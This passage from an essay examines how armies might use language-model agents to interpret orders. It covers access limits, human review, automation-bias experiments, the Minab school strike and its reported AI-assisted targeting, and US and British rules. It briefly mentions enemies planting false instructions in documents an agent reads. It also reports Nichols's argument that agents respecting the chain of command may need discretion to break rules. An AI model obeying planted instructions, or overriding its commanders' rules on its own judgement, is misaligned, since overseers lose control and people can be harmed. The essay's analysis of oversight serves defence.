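Software permissions work without anyone having to interpret the order. Freestone recommends strict limits on which actions a model can trigger in other systems and what information it can reach. One standard method is role-based access control, which gives each user only the rights attached to their role, such as logistics planner.

In the bridge example, such a role could enforce the earlier rule that the engineering agent may plan a demolition but not trigger it. If the agent took "deny" to mean immediate demolition, it could produce a bad plan but couldn't carry it out. The limit would also hold if an enemy planted a false instruction in a document the agent read. Freestone notes that restricting users to structured prompts makes such manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it.

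The agent's reading would still be wrong, and the agent could advise the company commander to prepare for the wrong task or send the platoon sergeant a message telling him to fire the charges by hand. Permissions also don't prevent failures to act. If the brigade is withdrawing and the agent wrongly concludes that the bridge must stay up, it never asks for the command to fire the charges, which it lacks.

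A staff can combine permissions with logic by building the rule into the firing system, so that the system rejects every request until it has received the brigade's authorisation. This controls what the system does during the operation, whereas a model checker only examines the plan beforehand. Someone must still specify correctly which message counts as authorisation.

Whoever sets a permission also chooses an interpretation of the order. A lock that only the battalion commander can release would suit 85 percent of the commanders in the earlier invented figures, but not the 15 percent who wanted the company commander to decide. The permissions therefore have to change with the operation, and someone must remember to change the lock when the staff switches from attack to withdrawal. Freestone would avoid the problem by keeping agents out of command systems.

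## Human approval and responsibility

Clarifying questions, formal orders and permissions all leave some decisions to a person. Armed forces often respond to worries about language models by promising that a human will approve whatever the model produces, but this offers little protection unless that person can recognise when the model has misread an order.

Suppose an operations officer at battalion has to approve the model's plan, which lets the company commander blow up the bridge on his own judgement. If she knows that the brigade needs the bridge for its attack on Thursday, she will probably question that part of the plan. Otherwise, the plan looks competent and she has no reason to object.

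She also needs to see how the model interpreted the order. A note such as "the order doesn't specify who may destroy the bridge; this plan assumes the company commander may" gives her something to correct, which a map with an "approve" button does not. Showing sources also helps. If the draft gives A Company priority of fires and the screen shows that the line came from last week's order, she can tell that nobody has decided it for this battle.

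Reviewing a plan takes time, and the review achieves nothing if the officer isn't free to reject it. The pressure to approve may come from small things. A headquarters may demand a written reason for each rejection and none for an approval, or its commander may complain about delays but never about plans she approved with too little scrutiny. Even a careful officer learns from this that it is easier to approve.

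The person who gave an order is usually the best one to check a model's interpretation of it, because they know the intent best. If a battalion commander orders a company to "deny" a bridge, the company commander is a poor choice to check the interpretation, since he may not be sure what "deny" means there either. Explaining the interpretation back to the battalion commander, known as a back-brief, would test it more thoroughly than the company commander's signature.

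### How many errors get through

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and misreads the order in 2 percent of them, or 20. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of those errors stops 14 and misses six. These figures and the other catch rates below are invented.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Has time and the relevant facts | 70% | 6 |
| Has to hurry | 40% | 12 |
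| Has come to trust the model | 20% | 16 |

Reviewing 1,000 outputs for five minutes each takes 83 hours, so a staff that wants to benefit from the model's speed will be tempted to spend less time on each one. If the model triples its output and the staff doesn't grow, there are 60 errors and less time to check each output. If reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors, 36 get through, six times as many as in the first row.

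Reviewers also reject sound work. If this reviewer rejects 5 percent of the 980 correct outputs, she makes 49 groundless objections along with her 14 justified ones. More than three-quarters of her objections are then groundless, and her commander may start pressing her to object less often.

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If this carries over to orders, reviewers will miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors. The more accurate model would still be worth having, because a reviewer who misses 30 percent of 10 errors lets three through, while one who misses 7 percent of 500 lets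 35 through. But a staff can't assume that it will catch the same share of errors from an accurate model as it did from an inaccurate one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem that it didn't flag. Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both errors in 1999, with students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

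The missed events are closer to the problem with orders, because an officer may carefully check each open question a model lists without asking what the list omits.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was highly competent, and others that it was less so.

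People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected their responses.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the model too much. The study can't establish that, because Horowitz and Kahn measured how much participants already knew and didn't train anyone. They also studied members of the public, who had nothing at stake if they misidentified an aircraft.

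Medicine offers better evidence about professionals. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 test cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
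| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Those cases may have been harder, which could account for part of the gap.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They had first completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors who received advice without errors. The comparison shows the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, but not how the doctors would have done alone. It also suggests that general training in AI does not fully protect people from being misled by its errors.

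The best-known military cases date from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that training had taught operators to trust the Patriot's software.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many misreadings officers catch when they review orders or plans written by a language model. The 70 percent in the example above could therefore be far too high or too low.

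### Training and screen design

People appear to check a machine's advice more carefully when they have seen it fail than when they have only been warned that it can. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced the risk of following a wrong diagnosis, but some participants still did so.

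A staff could do the same by planting misreadings in a model's drafts during an exercise. The battalion might give its officers 50 plans, ten of which would destroy the bridge too early or leave it standing when the brigade is withdrawing. The staff could then measure how many of the misreadings the officers catch, and the officers would see misreadings more often than in normal work. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the scans their screeners check for similar reasons. In a real operation, the staff would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them.

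Screens can also be designed to prompt people to think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. In some versions, participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. They followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a staff that can choose its own tools may choose more pleasant but less effective ones.

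Before she opens the model's plan, the operations officer could write down who is authorized to destroy the bridge. If her answer differs from the model's, someone has to settle the question. If she can't answer, she isn't yet able to approve the plan.

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice helps the reviewer less than one might expect. Gagan Bansal and his colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A model that guesses the purpose of an order can write a persuasive defence of that guess. The order's original wording is better evidence because the reviewer can see how much it leaves unclear.

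### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media say 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security describes three impacts and cites evidence that the weapons were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile hit directly.

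The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March. Officials told reporters that it had been nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth plan to withhold the result until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of the public information therefore comes from officials who described the findings to journalists.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account, which is the fullest. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images taken over almost a decade showed changes at the site, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An American intelligence analyst recorded some of the changes in 2019, but in a system not linked to the military's main targeting database. That database still listed the site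 as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when the war began.

An officer who checked the target against the database would have found that they matched, because the target came from the wrong entry in that database.

A second reviewer helps little against an error that depends on a fact neither reviewer can see. If a model makes 20 errors and two reviewers each catch 70 percent independently, only about two errors get past both. If five of the 20 depend on such a fact, each reviewer can still catch 70 percent by finding 14 of the other 15, but about five errors now get past both. A third or fourth reviewer with the same files would find none of those five.

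CNN's reporting, as relayed by The New Arab, complicates this account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, the people involved may not have known about the school, but they had a warning that their information was out of date. In that case, fresh satellite images would probably have shown them the school, and they didn't look because they were in a hurry.

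Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing the Washington Post, reports that staff at U.S. Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System and apparently expected it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The staff and Palantir may each have assumed that the other was checking the data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, and that a failure to configure them properly would have been preventable.

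The role of AI in choosing the target is much less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. They also thought human error was more likely than new technology to have caused the strike. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the school.

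Maven is more than a chatbot, and Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, its current commander, has also said that people decide what to strike and when. Neither statement covers how long the person had to decide or what was on the screen. If ten reviewers split 1,000 suggested targets and each worked twelve hours, they would have had about seven minutes per target, but nobody has published the real numbers.

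Investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to The Straits Times, but the available evidence does not establish that a model misread an order. The commander presumably wanted to hit a military site, and everyone understood that. As with the false report about a Chinese ship, a wrong fact reached decision-makers in a form they were used to trusting.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The software might detect a playground if it has new satellite images, but if it checks only the targeting database, it would confirm the old entry again. It would help more to connect the analyst's notes to that database and have the software block any target with an old entry until someone re-verifies it. Without that block, staff in a hurry could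 dismiss the new alerts too.

### What American rules require

The main American policy on human judgement and weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It dates from 2012, and the current version from 2023. Its central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats have explained at United Nations talks that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew may have to let a defensive gun fire at incoming missiles automatically, because no person could react in time. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator,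 and it permits such weapons after senior officials review them.

The directive doesn't seem to apply to most planning tools, because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A model that drafts the company's order for the bridge does not fire weapons, so the directive would not require anyone to check how the model interpreted "deny". A lawyer could argue that software closely tied to a weapon is part of the weapon system, since the military defines that term to include related equipment. That argument is plausible for a program that passes targets to a missile launcher, but much weaker for one that writes the fourth paragraph of an order.

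A planning model can still shape the use of force more than the weapon does. A human who fires the charges on a bridge at 0540 because he was ordered to has exercised very little judgement about whether to destroy it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending, and no credible public report of a revised text has appeared since. The update may be late, or the department may have issued it without publishing it. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether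 it covers planning tools.

The memorandum applies to AI across national security, including planning. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This requirement is sensible, but it assumes that the objectives are clear, and a perfectly steerable model could still pursue the wrong reading of "deny".

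The sentence in the Trump administration's national security AI memorandum that makes commanders accountable refers to "these obligations", which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for the use of AI in the chain of command. Older military law and custom already make commanders answerable for the plans they approve, but the memorandum adds little about what they must know before they approve one.

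More detailed rules may follow. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and a training curriculum and standard testing methods within 120. The curriculum must teach staff what current AI can and can't do. Given the results from Pakistan, it would probably help more if staff also practiced catching a model's mistakes.

The Pentagon already has stricter rules for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. No equivalent rule seems to be public for orders and plans, so an officer may have to label code written by a model but not instructions it wrote for a company.

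### British and international positions

Britain's defence ministry set out principles in 2022 for AI throughout its armed forces, covering planning tools as well as weapons. One requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and a defined means of human control. Another requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the systems and their outputs. This second principle comes closer to addressing misread orders than Directive 3000.09 does, because an officer who doesn't know how the model interpreted "deny" arguably doesn't understand its plan. But the principles leave "appropriate" as open to interpretation as the American directive does, and they give officers no test they could apply under pressure.

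International talks have concentrated on weapons. According to Kate Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A later study of robots and mission command by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons used to discuss "meaningful human control" and now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

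Adding "control" makes the requirement stricter than the American wording. An officer can exercise judgement by approving a plan and having no further involvement, while control implies that somebody can still stop it. For a demolition, the difference matters in the hours between the approval and the explosion, when the brigade may change its mind.

### Agents as tools or subordinates

In an essay for War on the Rocks, Cody Nichols, an American officer with a background in cyber operations, argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates, give them intent, qualify them on real missions, and trust them to carry on when they lose contact. He rejects the assumption, found in rules about approval, that machines just help the people who give orders.

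His evidence comes from dozens of agents he has run as a hobby since 2023, on computers in his basement, to find underpriced hardware and buy it before scalpers can. He reports that agents can receive intent because he failed to convey it at first, refined his approach and eventually learned how. This experience is useful, but he gives no count of how often his agents misread him, and buying the wrong graphics card does far less harm than losing a bridge.

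Nichols acknowledges that agents' abilities are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model could do. He therefore wants commanders to look at an agent's results task by task, as they would a soldier's qualifications. But a soldier's qualifications also help a commander predict how the soldier will do on similar tasks. Nichols's own example suggests that an agent's results may not, so an agent that has correctly interpreted "secure" in fifty exercises may still misinterpret "deny".

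Nichols relies on trust, but he also limits his agents with kill switches and restrictions on their tools. His method is therefore partly the kind of control that Freestone recommends, though they disagree about what an agent may do within those limits.

Freestone would bar agents from issuing orders and accessing command systems. He would accept models for low-stakes work such as summarising, querying and translating, but advises against using them for tasks that involve a high level of trust or autonomous decisions. Because he holds machines to a stricter standard than people, he would keep that restriction even if models became as reliable as people.

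The stakes of a summary depend on who reads it, which is a problem for his line between safer and riskier uses. The report about the Chinese ship began with a chatbot query, which seems to be one of the uses he considers safer. Even if a staff keeps an agent out of the command system, someone can copy its interpretation of an order into that system by hand, and a human reviewer then has to catch any misreading.

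Nichols and Freestone agree about who is responsible. Nichols writes that giving a person a position makes that person answerable, that giving an agent a position does not, and that commanders "must own every authority and risk". The agents he treats as subordinates therefore differ from human ones. A commander who gives a lieutenant clear orders and sound training can share the blame with him if he disobeys, but can't share it with an agent.

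The June memorandum also fits poorly with the idea of agents in the chain of command. It defines that chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals", and "individuals" normally means people. Nichols points to the phrase about systems that "respect the chain of command" and argues that respect requires the discretion to break a rule. That reads a lot into one verb, since the phrase may only mean that software should not act without authority.

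Plans for new headquarters also leave open whether a machine can hold a place in the chain of command between a colonel and a captain. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth ordered a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, and a Senate draft bill would authorise something similar. A human four-star officer would lead the command, which would decide who buys and fields the machines.

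Hepworth and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely, and that it can't work when one soldier directs many robots. They prefer meaningful human command, in which a person sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk and then delegates. They also reviewed the principles of mission command, such as trust, shared understanding and initiative, and judged that several apply to machines only in some contexts. That judgment is fair, but it leaves the commander to work out which contexts those are.

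Devitt proposes the most specific mechanism, an advance control directive. Responsible people would decide beforehand, with expert help and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do. The proposal addresses the problem that some machines act too fast for a person to follow and others too slowly for a person to stay alert. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

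The staff would first have to learn how the system behaves. Devitt proposes using simulation to slow down fast systems, so that people can examine each decision, and to speed up slow ones. The staff could run an agent through five quiet days of watching the bridge in an hour and see what it does when a single vehicle appears on the fourth night. They would then write the directive and accept responsibility for what the system does under it. The standing guidance for a company that loses radio contact applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

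| Proposal | Who is responsible | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Freestone: keep agents out of command | The human commander | The staff's judgement of which tasks are low-stakes |
| Nichols: command agents as subordinates | The human commander, for every authority and risk | The agent, on missions unlike those it qualified on |
| Hepworth and colleagues: command in place of control | The commander who sets intent and delegates | The agent's grasp of the intent |
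| Devitt: advance control directives | The people who authorise the directive | The foresight of its authors, and the system's reading of their text |

Devitt's account of responsibility also applies to ordinary approval. In her summary, people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, had the knowledge and ability to make it, and could reasonably foresee the result. An officer who has thirty seconds, no sources and no real power to refuse hardly meets those conditions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. At Minab, the moral responsibility of whoever approved the target may depend on whether the alerts about old data reached that person. It would have been hard to foresee a school at the target without seeing the alerts, but anyone who dismissed them could at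 least have foreseen a mistake.

A trial published in 2001 by Peter Ditto and his colleagues makes the medical precedent less encouraging. It included 401 older patients, each paired with the person who would decide for them, usually a spouse or child. The researchers asked these decision-makers to predict which treatments the patient would want in various illnesses. Neither having the patient's written directive in front of them nor having discussed it with the patient made their predictions significantly more accurate.

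Those directives described in prose situations that the patients had never experienced, and the readers already knew the patients well. A military directive could do better because its writers can watch how the system follows it and revise it before it matters. They would need to test it on cases they hadn't thought of while writing and decide in advance what the system should do when no instruction fits.
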